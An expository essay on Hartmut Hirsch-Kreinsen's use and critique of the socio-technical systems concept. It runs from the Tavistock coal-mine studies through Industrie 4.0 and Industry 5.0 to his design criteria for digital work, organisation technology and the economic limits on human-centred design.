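# Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen on Socio-Technical Systems and the Design of Digital Work

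## The socio-technical system, from British coal mines to Industrie 4.0

Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen is a German industrial sociologist at TU Dortmund University who studies how digital technology changes work in factories and warehouses. Since about 2014 he has approached this question through the concept of the socio-technical system, which he both promotes and criticises. A socio-technical system is a work unit made up of technology, people and organisation, each of which affects how the others function. The practical advice is to design all three together instead of installing the machines first and fitting the jobs around them.

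Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a social research institute in London, developed the idea of the socio-technical system around 1950 while studying why mechanisation in British coal mines had raised output so little. Hirsch-Kreinsen's chapter for Kopp and Ittermann (2018), *Konzeptionelle Perspektiven von Arbeit in der digitalisierten Logistik*, mistakenly places these studies in Wales. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981), who was one of the two original researchers, places the first study in the South Yorkshire coalfield and the most thorough one in Durham.

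### What the longwall changed

Before machines reached the coal face, miners worked in small groups, each responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. The men in these "hand-got" teams worked close together, did every task themselves and formed strong bonds, according to a retelling of Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth's 1951 paper by Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic management studies.

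Mechanisation replaced the small faces with one very long face, the longwall, and spread the cycle over three shifts. Trist, Higgin and colleagues describe the routine in *Alternative Work Organizations*. On the first shift, cuttermen undercut the coal with electrical machines, scufflers cleared out the cut, and a driller prepared the face for the explosives that broke the coal loose. On the second, fillers shovelled the coal on to a conveyor and propped the roof as they went. On the third, pullers moved the conveyor and the steel supports forward while stonemen extended the tunnels. Each man had one task and nobody at the face had charge of the whole cycle, so supervisors took over coordinating it.

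Such a cycle stalls when any group leaves its work unfinished or does it badly, and under the usual pay system no group lost by doing so. On the conventional longwall that Trist and colleagues observed, the cuttermen were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers, who were paid by the ton, gave little thought to how their props would hinder the pullers. The pullers in turn left old supports in the track of the cutting machine. Management paid for the extra work, so the men who inherited it had no reason to object. Work outside the main tasks took up 32 per cent of working time at the coal face, and the researchers estimated that the groups had created 25 of those 32 percentage points for one another. The supervisors spent their shifts dealing with breakdowns and bargaining over a price list of 170 items.

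Trist recalls that absence across the industry averaged about 20 per cent in 1949, disputes were frequent, and men were leaving for the factories. That year Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire, where better roof control had made it possible to work a new seam, the Haighmoor, with short faces. The area general manager had devised the technical scheme, but the men had proposed staffing it with groups that swapped roles and shifts among themselves and needed very little supervision. Absence was low there and productivity was high. The miners explained that they had revived practices from before mechanisation.

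The regional coal board wanted no publicity for this and refused to let the research continue. It maintained that self-governing groups might work on short faces but could never run a longwall. This was a reasonable objection to the Haighmoor evidence, because both the layout and the organisation had changed there. Testing it required a longwall with the usual equipment but a different kind of team.

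### The same machines with a different team

Trist's researchers found such teams in Durham, where miners called them "composite". They compared one with a conventional longwall at a neighbouring pit in the same seam, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. The 41 composite miners worked as a single team, shared one wage equally and rotated among tasks and shifts by their own scheme. A shift that finished early went straight on to the next task, which a conventional shift could not do because that task belonged to another group.

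| | Conventional longwall | Composite longwall |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Groups with separate pay | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks per man (average) | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence, as share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output per man and shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

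The tonnage figures overstate the composite team's advantage. Its output per man was about 50 percent higher, but its coal was thicker (26 inches against 21) and its haulage worked better. Trist and colleagues therefore measured each face against an estimate of what its conditions permitted, and adjusted for the conventional face's poorer haulage. This reduces the advantage to about 20 percent. They also had only one face of each kind, and they expected the best conventional faces to outperform the weaker composite ones. They judged that the comparison established the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size.

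In the first comparison, the effect of rotating tasks also cannot be separated from the effects of the pay scheme and self-selection, because the composite miners had chosen their own team-mates and up to 42 per cent of their possible earnings depended on the whole team's output. A second comparison was between two adjacent composite panels with identical equipment and the same pay agreement. The men on one panel tended to stick to a single task and workplace, while those on the other moved freely. The free-moving panel consistently extracted 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal and had an absence rate of 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent on the other. When thinner coal and shorter shifts made the work heavier, absence rose on the panel with fixed places and stayed level on the free-moving one. Pay cannot explain these differences, which are much smaller than those in the first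 comparison, as one would expect between two composite teams.

### Three subsystems and joint optimisation

Trist concluded that work with a given technology can be organised in different ways, and that the choice has economic as well as human consequences. He distinguished a social and a technical component, and Hirsch-Kreinsen splits the social one into people and organisation. Hirsch-Kreinsen bases his definition on a 1963 text by the Tavistock researcher A. K. Rice. Rice had applied the approach at the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, where loom workers organised themselves into groups, each responsible for a set of looms.

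Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026), in *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design*, defines the three subsystems. The technological subsystem now includes digital systems. The human one covers the structure of employment and the skills the work demands, and the organisational one covers workplace structures, management functions and the company's business model. Technology limits what designers can do with people and organisation, but the social and psychological characteristics of people and organisation also affect how the technology functions. Two Durham pits used the same kind of cutting machine, but the work cycle usually lagged in one and often ran ahead of schedule in the other.

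The principle of joint optimisation follows from this interdependence. It requires that technology, people's work and organisation be designed together, rather than one being fixed first and the others fitted to it. Abbas and Michael (2023), in *Socio-Technical Theory*, quote an early Tavistock formulation that the best state of the whole tends to require a less than optimal state of each part. Under the conventional longwall method, by contrast, management paid cuttermen by the yard and fillers by the ton. Each group maximised its own output, and the cycle as a whole fell behind.

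Hirsch-Kreinsen gives the principle two aims that people usually pursue separately. The first is human-centred work, meaning varied and complete tasks, room for decision, chances to learn and tolerable strain. The second is efficiency, which he expects to rise *because* working conditions improve. This causal link gives the concept its political appeal, since a works council and a production manager can want the same design for different reasons. The link is also an empirical claim that could be false.

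Results after the coal studies were mixed. Guest, Knox and Warhurst (2022), in *Humanizing work in the digital age*, count three of the four main Norwegian experiments as successes. These made workers more satisfied and production more efficient, but hardly spread to other firms. In the Indian mills, a 1970 follow-up found group working intact in the first experimental mill, weakened in two and gone from the fourth. Guest and colleagues also cite a 1982 review of 134 interventions in the United States, of which about 53 per cent involved autonomous work groups and only 16 per cent involved any technical change. The technical changes seem to have been the least successful. Most experimenters, then, reorganised people around existing machines. There is decent evidence that self-governing groups can work well with a given technology, but the other half of joint optimisation, shaping the technology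 itself to suit good work, has been tested far less. That half matters more for digital systems, because they are still under development when companies plan the jobs around them.

### Why the concept faded and came back

Managers had reasons to dislike composite working that were unrelated to output. It shortened the price list from 170 items to seven and made one of three shift overseers unnecessary, and some first-line supervisors felt their jobs had vanished. Trist reports that the National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results when it received them in 1958 but had other priorities, such as closing uneconomic pits. When he asked a union leader in Ahmedabad in 1976 why other mills had not copied the Calico scheme, the leader said the owners did not want to share power.

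The concept flourished in the 1960s and 1970s, when labour was scarce and better-educated workers rejected monotonous jobs. It then merged into a wider movement for the quality of working life, centred in Scandinavia. Guest and colleagues date the decline from the mid-1970s and blame the oil crisis, the depression that followed and less interested governments. Volvo eventually closed Kalmar and Uddevalla, the two car plants that had made group work famous. Hirsch-Kreinsen also attributes the decline to his own discipline, where researchers on work had largely lost sight of technology in the two decades before 2018 and so had little use for a concept that covered both.

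Digitalisation changed that. In 2011 a group of academics and business representatives launched Industrie 4.0, a government-backed programme to modernise German industry with networked digital technology. Engineers began to describe factories in which workpieces would route themselves from machine to machine. People who doubted that such technology alone would determine the future of work needed a framework for their argument. They could turn to the socio-technical concept, which had already been used against Frederick Taylor's scientific management, the doctrine of splitting work into narrow tasks under close control.

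Several groups brought the concept of the socio-technical system back into use. The official recommendations for Industrie 4.0, which the engineering academy acatech and the government's advisory body Forschungsunion published in 2013, already used it, and Hirsch-Kreinsen (2014) cites them for it in *Wandel von Produktionsarbeit*. By his account, engineers, politicians and researchers close to the unions all took it up. He developed the concept for the new conditions. In the 2014 article he reviewed the existing research on automation, asked how self-regulating production systems would affect operators, skilled workers and managers, and concluded that no single best form of work was in sight. Later he derived design criteria for digital work from the concept, and he criticized its idea of technology and its neglect of markets.

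### Industrie 4.0 and Industry 5.0

In 2021 the European Commission proposed Industry 5.0, a concept that starts from human-centred, sustainable and resilient industry. Hirsch-Kreinsen finds the common view that Industrie 4.0 is about technology and Industry 5.0 about values too simple. Industrie 4.0 came from computer scientists, engineers and manufacturers who wanted a more competitive economy after the financial crisis. But it developed within the German system of cooperation between state, business and unions, including the metalworkers' union, and the design of work was a topic from the outset. He therefore describes work in Industrie 4.0 as a "loosely coupled dependent variable", meaning that digitalisation comes first and influences work without fully determining it.

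Industry 5.0 reverses the order. It starts with norms for human-centred work, and companies are meant to choose technology that fits them. Hirsch-Kreinsen is less impressed by the execution. He calls the goals broad and unspecific, sees little involvement by companies so far, and notes that the German side regards Industry 5.0 as needless competition for Industrie 4.0.

Hirsch-Kreinsen treats the socio-technical approach as common ground between Industrie 4.0 and Industry 5.0, since advocates of both appeal to it. Read strictly, the approach fits neither. The Tavistock principle of joint optimisation rules out fixing any one part first, but in his account Industrie 4.0 begins with the technology and Industry 5.0 with the norms for work. A firm that took the principle literally would have to keep revising its idea of good work and its choice of machines in light of each other.

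Hirsch-Kreinsen's main texts on the subject run as follows:

- 2014: Hirsch-Kreinsen applies the concept to Industrie 4.0 in *Wandel von Produktionsarbeit*.
- 2018: in his chapter for Kopp and Ittermann he criticises the concept and proposes a broader notion of technology.
- 2019: with Anemari Karačić he edits *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit*, a volume on autonomous systems and artificial intelligence at work.
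- 2023: in *Industry 4.0: Options for Human-Oriented Work Design* he gives an English summary of the design options.
- 2026: Hirsch-Kreinsen compares Industrie 4.0 with Industry 5.0 and predicts that both, and the debate on human-centred work with them, will lose political weight.

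## How work is designed at the three interfaces

Joint optimisation means planning technology, work and organisation together, but the principle does not specify where to start. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023), in *Industry 4.0*, starts at the interfaces, where two of the three parts meet, and derives his design criteria from the dependencies there. For example, a tablet on an assembly bench can display the state of the whole order or one instruction after another. Whether the worker can act on this information depends on what the organisation lets that worker decide, so perfecting the tablet alone settles very little about the job.

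The criteria go back to Social Manufacturing and Logistics, a 2015–2016 project funded by the federal economics ministry. In it, his group of sociologists worked with Michael ten Hompel's chair for materials handling and warehousing at TU Dortmund. Ittermann, Niehaus and colleagues describe in *Social Manufacturing and Logistics* (2016) how the team reviewed existing studies and interviewed representatives of three associations, three technology developers and four companies that used the technology. "Social" in the title refers both to functions borrowed from social media, through which people, machines and goods exchange messages, and to the social setting that a new system has to fit. The model has one element for each interface: hybrid interaction between people and machines, flexibly integrated work, and decentralised systems.

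### Technology and people

A digital system can give workers strict instructions, which narrows what they decide and lowers the skill the job requires. Hirsch-Kreinsen calls this solution technology-centred. The system can instead assist workers, so that the work stays varied and they learn while doing it. An association representative in the project asked whether a tablet lifts its user to a new level of problem-solving or constantly tells them what to do. *Social Manufacturing and Logistics* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, ten Hompel and colleagues, 2018) links the two options to different divisions of labour. When software controls the process, most employees only carry out tasks and a few experts install and maintain the system. Skilled workers steer the process themselves when the software serves as a tool.

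Hirsch-Kreinsen prefers assistance and gives criteria for it:

- Context sensitivity means fitting the system to the conditions and strains of the particular job. It may automate an especially heavy task, or supply information at the moment a worker needs it and so prevent stressful interruptions.
- Adaptivity means adjusting the help to each worker's level of skill, so that a beginner gets more guidance than an expert and both can go on learning.
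- Complementarity means dividing functions between person and machine by their different strengths, flexibly and in a way workers can see and control.

The argument for complementarity is practical as well as humane. Hirsch-Kreinsen's lecture slides *Industrie 4.0* (2015) take up the "ironies of automation", a phrase from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. While an automated plant runs normally, its operators watch a monotonous routine and gradually lose the understanding of it that they need when something unexpected happens. A system that only instructs workers may therefore require less skill for months and then leave nobody able to deal with a breakdown.

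The interviews are less clear about how much control workers need. One developer thought that such systems work in the long run only if users can intervene, or at least feel that they keep control in an emergency. A stop button that reassured users but did not work would meet the second condition but not the criterion of complementarity. In 2026 Hirsch-Kreinsen summed up the requirement for AI-based systems as "explainable AI", meaning methods that show why a system produced a given output. This covers transparency but not control, since a worker may understand a decision and still have no power to change it.

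One of the project's companies, a maker of fastening and assembly technology, had introduced transport robots in its goods-receiving area. The robots carry deliveries to the store, coordinate with one another and stop when a person comes close. Employees can halt them and clear faults using on-screen guidance, and they have more time to check incoming goods. The company's representative recalled a long-serving forklift driver who, if given a terminal that prescribed his route, would have said his own was better. The firm drew on such experience when it introduced the robots and left some decisions to employees. This account comes from management, as does the assurance that the robots would replace nobody.

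### People and organisation

At the second interface, Hirsch-Kreinsen asks how a company divides work into jobs, because good assistance is of little use to someone whose job consists of one movement. His main criterion is "holism". A complete job includes organising, planning and checking as well as carrying out, and it mixes demanding tasks with easier ones to keep the strain tolerable. In an example from TU Dortmund's *Perspektive zur Gestaltung von Interaktionsarbeit*, which came from a later project on technical services, a technician who repairs faults would also take the customer's report, help plan the repair and ask afterwards whether it had worked.

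His other criterion, "dynamics", concerns movement between jobs. Workers rotate among tasks to learn, specialists from different fields exchange ideas, and people have room to experiment on the shop floor. In technical services, project planning and maintenance staff could spend time in each other's departments. Loosely structured work also helps when machines fail in ways that no procedure covers, because somebody has to be free to respond.

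At its extreme, this produces what Hirsch-Kreinsen calls a "swarm organisation": a loose network of employees with different qualifications, none of whom has a defined task. The group decides who does what as problems arise, within rules and goals that management sets. Unlike the composite miners in Durham, its members have no known cycle of tasks to rotate through. The opposite is the polarised organisation, which sharply divides simple jobs from highly skilled ones. Hirsch-Kreinsen and colleagues concede that many highly automated plants already work largely this way.

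The example for this interface is an electronics manufacturer whose network matches customer orders with production, stock and final assembly. Automation took over some manual tasks and created others, such as setting up machines and clearing faults, which the firm could combine into more complete jobs. Employees moved between stations more often and coordinated their hours through a digital shift book, though they often still had to sort things out informally. But monitors at the workstations also displayed the required work steps. A job can thus become broader while the instructions for each part stay strict, which is a reason to examine the first two interfaces together.

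### Organisation and technology

The third interface concerns where decisions are made and which department makes them. Older factory IT was centralised, but newer systems place computing power in individual machines, containers and vehicles and connect them. A company can therefore also move decisions down to the units that do the work. Hirsch-Kreinsen expects flatter hierarchies and closer links between the shop floor and the planning and engineering departments. Production managers would hand over some of their decisions and spend more time coordinating. One company representative in the project wanted decentralised intelligence in a system that was still "controllable", and deliberately avoided the word "controlled".

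The technology allows this shift but does not require it. The degree of automation also limits which functions are left for people to organise. If a company fully automates scheduling, for example, it cannot assign scheduling to a team. Software designers therefore make organisational decisions early, often before anyone has discussed jobs.

Decentralisation can extend beyond the factory. A sensor manufacturer in the project found that its customers wanted complete solutions instead of single sensors, so it formed temporary teams across departments and countries to supply them. Head office steered the units through guidelines, key figures and budgets. Such arrangements can also weaken employees' ties to their firm, as TU Dortmund found among service technicians who spend most of their time at customers' sites. One managing director said that when a contract goes to another firm, the employees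 simply change into the new contractor's T-shirt.

### An order-picking assistant, designed twice

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company gives a handheld device to its order pickers, who collect the items in customers' orders from warehouse shelves. The device is designed first to instruct them and then to assist them.

| | Designed to instruct | Designed to assist |
|---|---|---|
| Who sequences the orders | Central software; the picker sees only the next shelf and quantity | The team, from a list of open orders with deadlines and a suggested route |
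| Who handles an empty shelf | The picker presses a fault key and moves on; a supervisor investigates | The picker looks up reserve stock and refills the shelf or splits the order |
| What workers learn | How to follow the device | Where stock runs short, why orders go wrong and how to plan a shift |

At the interface of technology and people, the assisting version gives new pickers step-by-step directions, which experienced pickers can switch off. At the interface of people and organisation, the team rotates among picking, restocking and checking, and draws up its own rota. At the interface of organisation and technology, the company must give the team access to its stock data and delivery deadlines. The supervisor sets priorities instead of assigning orders, and the pickers tell the planning department which goods are in the wrong place.

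If the company buys the assisting software but still judges each picker by items per hour, every minute spent on an empty shelf lowers the picker's figure. Pickers therefore press the fault key and leave the problem to someone else, much as the cuttermen on the longwall left coal behind for the fillers. Their job hardly changes, even though the device is well designed.

In the instructing version, central software can take all orders into account at once, so it may find shorter routes and avoid crowded aisles better than a team can. It also lets a company put new staff to work quickly. The drawback is that workers do less problem-solving. Hirsch-Kreinsen and colleagues cite research by Mättig and others that found fewer independent solutions in order picking. The framework cannot predict which version would ship more orders in a year; that would have to be measured.

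### What the design needs to succeed

Hirsch-Kreinsen does not expect good design to come about on its own. Workers may fear for their jobs, worry about data protection or suspect that the new system will monitor their performance. He recommends involving them and their representatives when a company chooses, designs and introduces the technology. In the illustration, that would mean asking the pickers before anyone decides what the device records. Participation also helps with the technical design, since the forklift driver knew things about the routes that were not in any manual.

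Managers also have to accept the design, and many resist changes to a hierarchy they know. Hirsch-Kreinsen proposes showing them successful cases from other firms and training them to lead by coordination and "motivation from afar". He admits a contradiction, which he leaves to further research. Self-organisation is supposed to grow from below, but successful digital change also depends on effective decisions from above.

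His remaining condition is training, which should narrow the gap between firms that use much technology and firms that use little, and between highly skilled and low-skilled employees. Ittermann and colleagues warn that when a reorganisation demands flexibility and self-organisation that workers lack the means to provide, the new freedom becomes stressful. A team that plans its own shift, for example, needs the time and knowledge to do so.

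### What the case studies found

The evidence comes mainly from about 23 company case studies that researchers at TU Dortmund carried out between 2014 and 2019. Most of the companies were small or medium-sized. They came from the metal and furniture industries, parts of the process industry, and logistics. The researchers generally interviewed managers and works councils and visited the sites, some more than once. The technology ranged from assistance systems for order picking to robots working beside people and largely autonomous transport vehicles. Some of it was still at the pilot stage.

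Hirsch-Kreinsen draws two scenarios from this material. In the first, work polarises. Companies with networked logistics systems created more complex jobs for the managers and supervisors who ran them, and kept simple jobs such as packing because automation would have cost more than cheap labour. Medium-skilled jobs declined. The second scenario is upgrading. Machines take over routine tasks, and the remaining employees need more skill because they have more information to work with. For example, a machine operator can use live data to decide the order of jobs.

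Hirsch-Kreinsen sees "good reasons for optimism" about upgrading, but the evidence for the upgrading and polarisation scenarios is uneven. His account of polarisation describes jobs that companies had already created or kept, while much of his account of upgrading reports what managers and other experts expected to happen. Managers who have just invested in a system have a reason to be optimistic about it.

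The project with ten Hompel had also identified another scenario, the automated factory, in which machines replace a large part of the workforce. Forecasts at the time varied widely. Ittermann and colleagues cite both a consultancy's prediction of about 390,000 additional industrial jobs within ten years and a calculation that more than 18 million German jobs could disappear "over time". Low-skilled jobs, at least, had not declined in number by the end of 2021. Ittermann (2023), in *Einfacharbeit in Produktion und Logistik in der digitalen Transformation*, counts 7.4 million people in such jobs in Germany, up from 6.3 million in 2012. Their share of employment rose from 18.3 to 19.2 per cent.

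Case studies of this kind can show that companies make different choices, how they make them and what obstacles they face. This is enough to support Hirsch-Kreinsen's main negative claim, that technology does not determine a single form of work. The case studies do not establish whether jointly designed work performs better. He reports no data on output, error rates or absence, and does not compare companies that followed his criteria with those that did not. An equivalent of the Durham comparison would need two similar warehouses using the same software, set to instruct workers in one and to assist them in the other.

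The project report claims too much when it says it is undisputed that this kind of design is the best basis for work suited to an ageing workforce. The claim is at most plausible, because the evidence is ten sets of interviews and a handful of good-practice cases, described mostly by the companies themselves.

### When workers prefer routine

The evidence that fits the framework least well comes from Hirsch-Kreinsen's own research. In 2026 he reported that low-skilled workers, for example in logistics, often prefer familiar, restrictive and predictable routines because they find them less stressful, and that employees had rejected experiments with group work on various occasions. He gives no figures and names no study, so it is impossible to say how common the preference is. But the group is large. By Ittermann's count, warehousing, delivery and cargo handling employ almost 1.5 million low-skilled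 workers in Germany, more than any other field.

If these workers mean what they say, complete tasks and self-organising teams are human-centred only by other people's standards. Hirsch-Kreinsen himself asks who the human in human-centred work is supposed to be. The objection is older than digital work. Ittermann and colleagues cite Jörg Sydow, who complained in 1985 that the socio-technical approach ignored individual preferences and could make work more intensive.

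One reply is that the preferences reflect past jobs. People who have only ever had narrow tasks may never have seen a good alternative, as the word "familiar" suggests. This would also explain the Haighmoor miners' preference, since they already knew the group work they proposed. But if experience shaped both groups' preferences, it gives no reason to trust the miners' wishes more than the warehouse workers'. The reply is also too convenient when a designer uses it against anyone who disagrees. A company could test it by letting pickers try the new arrangement for some months, with the right to go back, and then asking them again.

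A stronger reply is that the workers may have refused because of what they were offered. For someone on low pay, group work may mean extra responsibility, arguments over who does what, and pressure from colleagues, all for the same wage. Refusing that is sensible, and it is little evidence of how the same person would respond to more training, time and money. Hirsch-Kreinsen does not describe the rejected experiments, so readers can't tell whether they met his own conditions for success.

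The most practical answer is to stop giving everybody the same kind of job. Ittermann and colleagues describe an approach from the work psychologist Eberhard Ulich, in which members of a department take on different shares of a broad range of tasks. Some rotate and learn, while others keep to the tasks that suit them. In the warehouse, a picker could keep picking along the suggested route and later move into restocking or planning. The second Durham comparison suggests that this need not reduce performance much, since the panel with fixed places did only slightly worse than the free-moving one.

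However, such a compromise changes the framework. Holistic work becomes an option instead of a standard for every job, and a swarm without defined tasks cannot accommodate a person who wants one. The same few people may also end up doing all the planning while the rest only pick, which would reproduce polarisation inside the team. A company would have to give workers real access to the other tasks through paid training and regular chances to change.

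## What the concept leaves out: organisation technology, markets and costs

Paid training and regular chances to change jobs cost money, and the interface criteria don't indicate when a company would spend it. Hirsch-Kreinsen has criticised the socio-technical concept for this kind of omission since 2018. That April he told a sociology conference in Berlin that the concept was too static and not complex enough, according to Krzywdzinski's conference report, *Frühjahrstagung »Arbeit und Technik revisited«*. He raised three objections in his chapter for Kopp and Ittermann, published that November.

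Users of the concept understand technology as automation, meaning machines that take over tasks from people, and they assume that the technical and social parts of a system are only loosely linked. The coal-cutting machines in Durham fitted this description, so the researchers could compare forms of organisation while the technology stayed the same. This is harder with planning software, because software that assigns tasks is already part of how a team is organised.

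Another objection is that the analysis leaves out what happens outside the factory. Companies now exchange data with suppliers and customers, sell services along with their products and trade through online platforms. A warehouse cannot settle on a best combination of technology and work if a platform keeps changing the delivery deadlines. Hirsch-Kreinsen therefore wants to replace the fixed goal of joint optimisation with continual adjustment.

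His remaining objection is that the concept does not account for economic conditions. A. K. Rice acknowledged in 1963 that a socio-technical system depends on company strategy and on society, but the question of how remained open. Since the 1980s, industrial sociologists have linked computer control in factories to the change from sellers' markets, where manufacturers could sell most of what they made, to buyers' markets, where customers could insist on variety and speed. The concept gives researchers no way to examine whether today's digitalisation has similar causes.

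### Technology that organises production

To remedy this, Hirsch-Kreinsen went back to the "computer studies" that the Frankfurt Institute for Social Research published between 1974 and 1982. Sociologists usually asked how technology affects the organisation of work, but Gerhard Brandt and his Frankfurt colleagues mainly wanted to trace how economically motivated principles of organisation influence technical change. In their view, a company that wants to cut idle time between operations will look for computers that can do so. Krzywdzinski reports that he and two colleagues argued similarly at the Berlin conference that companies fit digital technology into the lean production systems they already have.

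Hirsch-Kreinsen also draws on Shoshana Zuboff, who in 1988 distinguished between technology that automates work and technology that "informates" it by producing data that managers can use to plan and control the process. From these sources he derives three functions of digital technology.

| Function | What the technology does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Replaces manual or mental work | Robots, 3D printing, networked engineering systems |
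| Tool | Supports workers and sometimes takes over part of a task | Exoskeletons, lifting aids, assistants for programming machines |
| Organisation technology | Plans, steers and monitors production, which managers and rules used to do | Mobile terminals for order control, data links between planning office and shop floor |

Organisation technology covers the whole production process rather than a single operation. It directs machines and workers but makes nothing itself. It uses existing capacity more fully, without adding any, according to criteria that somebody has set in advance.

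One of Hirsch-Kreinsen's examples is a fleet of driverless transport vehicles coupled to a system that generates work orders. He mentions it only briefly, but a hypothetical metalworks can supply the steps:

1. A customer orders 200 brackets. The planning software divides the order into cutting, drilling and coating, and reserves time on the machines.
2. The software sends the drilling order to a worker's screen and a matching transport order to a vehicle, which brings the cut metal to the drill.
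3. The vehicle reports the delivery and the worker reports the finished batch. The second message triggers the transport to the coating shop.
4. If the drill breaks down, the software holds the metal back, gives the vehicle another job and changes the order of work on the other screens.

The vehicle automates driving, and the screen is a tool for the worker at the drill. The link between transport and work orders organises the work. It replaces the foreman who decided which job came next and the dispatcher who sent for the material. The metalworks has no more drills than before, but they stand idle less often. Hirsch-Kreinsen expects such systems to make instructions clearer and deliveries more reliable, and often to standardise the work without making it less flexible.

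Supervisors coordinated the work on the conventional longwall, so a researcher could study coordination as part of the organisation. In the metalworks, coordination is built into the software. An analyst who treats the three subsystems separately would class the vehicles as technology and the order of jobs as organisation, and could overlook that the company bought both in one contract. The sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer had this kind of problem in mind when she warned in 2010 that the triad of technology, work and organisation was in danger of becoming "disharmonious".

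Workers do not necessarily prefer supervision by a foreman to digital control. Krzywdzinski summarises a conference paper by Eva-Maria Walker on control through digital assistance systems. Employees experienced this control as negative in some respects, but also valued it because it made performance assessment fairer.

Technology with an organising function is hardly new, since assembly lines determined who did what, and when, long before computers. Hirsch-Kreinsen also admits that the three functions are often hard to separate in practice. The better argument for the term "organisation technology" is the reach of the new systems. Software can rearrange the sequence of work every hour across several departments or firms, whereas a conveyor fixes one sequence on one line. In 1986 Norbert Altmann and colleagues described this potential for integration as still "latent", but Hirsch-Kreinsen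 thinks companies can now use it.

### Why workers still have to interpret the plan

In *Technik und Arbeit*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2021) explains why software that organises production usually does not determine what workers do. Planning software works with a model of the factory that leaves out much of what happens on the shop floor and relies on past data. Somebody has to reconcile the model with the actual factory, a task he calls "translation".

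In the metalworks, the system might record a delivery as complete although the crate contains the wrong size of metal. The worker at the drill has to notice this, correct the record so that the software does not plan with stock that isn't there, and decide whether to start another job. Workers therefore translate the plan into action and events on the shop floor into data. They sometimes depart from faulty instructions to keep production going. They may also continue their old routines alongside the digital ones, which the sociologist Friedrich Weltz called a "double reality". Hirsch-Kreinsen expects the need for translation to shrink as systems become able to handle unfamiliar situations themselves.

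How much freedom workers have in this depends on the equipment. Hirsch-Kreinsen names four features that matter: how autonomously the system runs, how detailed its instructions are, how well workers can follow what it is doing and how far they can intervene. A long-debated example is the numerically controlled machine tool, which follows a program. Some of these machines need elaborate programs that specialists write in an office, while others are simple enough for the operators to program at the machine, which gives them a much larger share of the planning.

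Hirsch-Kreinsen calls his position "soft" determinism. He argues that organisation technology sets the range of ways companies can arrange work, the particular equipment narrows that range, and the users decide the rest. This is more cautious than his 2018 chapter, where he described the effects on work as ultimately undetermined. He now accepts that some equipment leaves hardly any alternatives. He also cites findings that developers are gaining influence over the companies that use their systems. A small firm that buys a standard package may therefore end up with a division of labour that nobody in the firm chose.

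### Market economics and production economics

The corridor does not explain why one company uses its room for manoeuvre to widen jobs and another to narrow them. Hirsch-Kreinsen argues in *Das Konzept des Soziotechnischen Systems* (2018) that the central factor is a tension between market economics and production economics. Market economics concerns what a company must offer to sell its products, such as variety and quick delivery, while production economics concerns what makes manufacturing cheap, such as long runs and steady use of the machines. For example, an urgent special order may please a customer but disrupt a whole day's production.

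Companies use organisation technology to handle this conflict. They want it to make production both more standardised and more flexible, which are opposing aims. In Hirsch-Kreinsen's extended concept, organisation technology is therefore what connects work on the shop floor with the economic conditions around the firm, a connection the Tavistock concept lacked.

Two companies can buy the same vehicles and planning software and still end up with different jobs. Suppose one builds special machines and its orders change every week. A rigid plan would soon be out of date, so the company lets its teams alter the sequence of tasks. The other makes standard screws in large numbers and competes on price, so it gains more from a fixed sequence and detailed instructions.

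Hirsch-Kreinsen concludes that the relation between organisation technology and work is undetermined, because the balance between market and production differs between companies and sectors. He adds that digital technologies also have some general effects on work. The conclusion is sound for technology, but it gives designers less freedom than it seems to. In the screw factory, price competition may restrict the choice of jobs as much as any machine could. He also gives no rule for which side of the tension will prevail, so the theory is better at explaining a company's choice afterwards than at predicting it.

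### The charge of voluntarism

By 2026 these limits on choice had become the main point of Hirsch-Kreinsen's criticism. In his essay of that year, he calls the socio-technical approach "overly voluntaristic", meaning that its users overestimate how freely designers can choose. He says they concentrate on the immediate work process and neglect the outside conditions that shape it. He repeats the objection that they understand technology only as automation, but no longer proposes organisation technology as the remedy. Most of his new material is about economics and politics.

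Hirsch-Kreinsen rejects any uniform approach to human-centred work because sectors differ. Low-skilled work in standardised logistics, skilled assembly and the monitoring of a process plant are organised on different principles and offer different prospects for development. Job rotation, for instance, is a modest change for packers whose tasks take a day to learn, but it could require years of training in a chemical plant.

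Costs are a more serious objection to the concept. Hirsch-Kreinsen reports that human-oriented design has positive economic effects only in the long term, and that in the short term it often brings costs and risks that are hard to quantify. For example, a hypothetical company might spend €100,000 on training and reorganisation and save €30,000 a year from the third year on. After five years it has recovered €90,000, which is still €10,000 less than it spent. After eight years it has recovered €180,000. A large company may be able to wait that long, but a small one with a five-year loan probably can't.

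Companies under competitive pressure to innovate are tempted to install the technology without redesigning the work, and to rely on employees to adapt informally. Workers will often correct faulty data and work around bad instructions anyway, so management gets some of the benefits of skilled work without paying for the redesign.

If Hirsch-Kreinsen is right about the timing, a manager who must show results within two years may have no reason to improve working conditions, even if better conditions raise efficiency, as joint optimisation assumes. But he cites no study to support the timing and gives no amounts, so it is unclear how long companies would have to wait for the gains or how many could afford to wait.

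His evidence on the spread of Industrie 4.0 is more specific. Citing Lerch and colleagues (2024), he describes a setback in German manufacturing. Companies have introduced hardly any cutting-edge applications in recent years, and investment by small and medium-sized firms has stagnated or partly declined. Only some large companies and equipment manufacturers have expanded their advanced applications. He reports the direction of these changes but gives no figures, and the changes concern the use of digital technology rather than the quality of jobs. They fit his view that small firms have limited means, but they do not show that the cost of good work design held any firm back.

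Employee representatives have changed their priorities too. After living through crises, many works councils see digital technology only as a way to replace jobs and often resist it. Unions are moving away from work design because they are trying to prevent relocations and job losses. One union representative told Hirsch-Kreinsen that "the hut is burning". The concept therefore has less appeal as common ground between works councils and managers, since a works council that expects a new system to eliminate a third of the jobs has little interest in making the remaining ones more varied.

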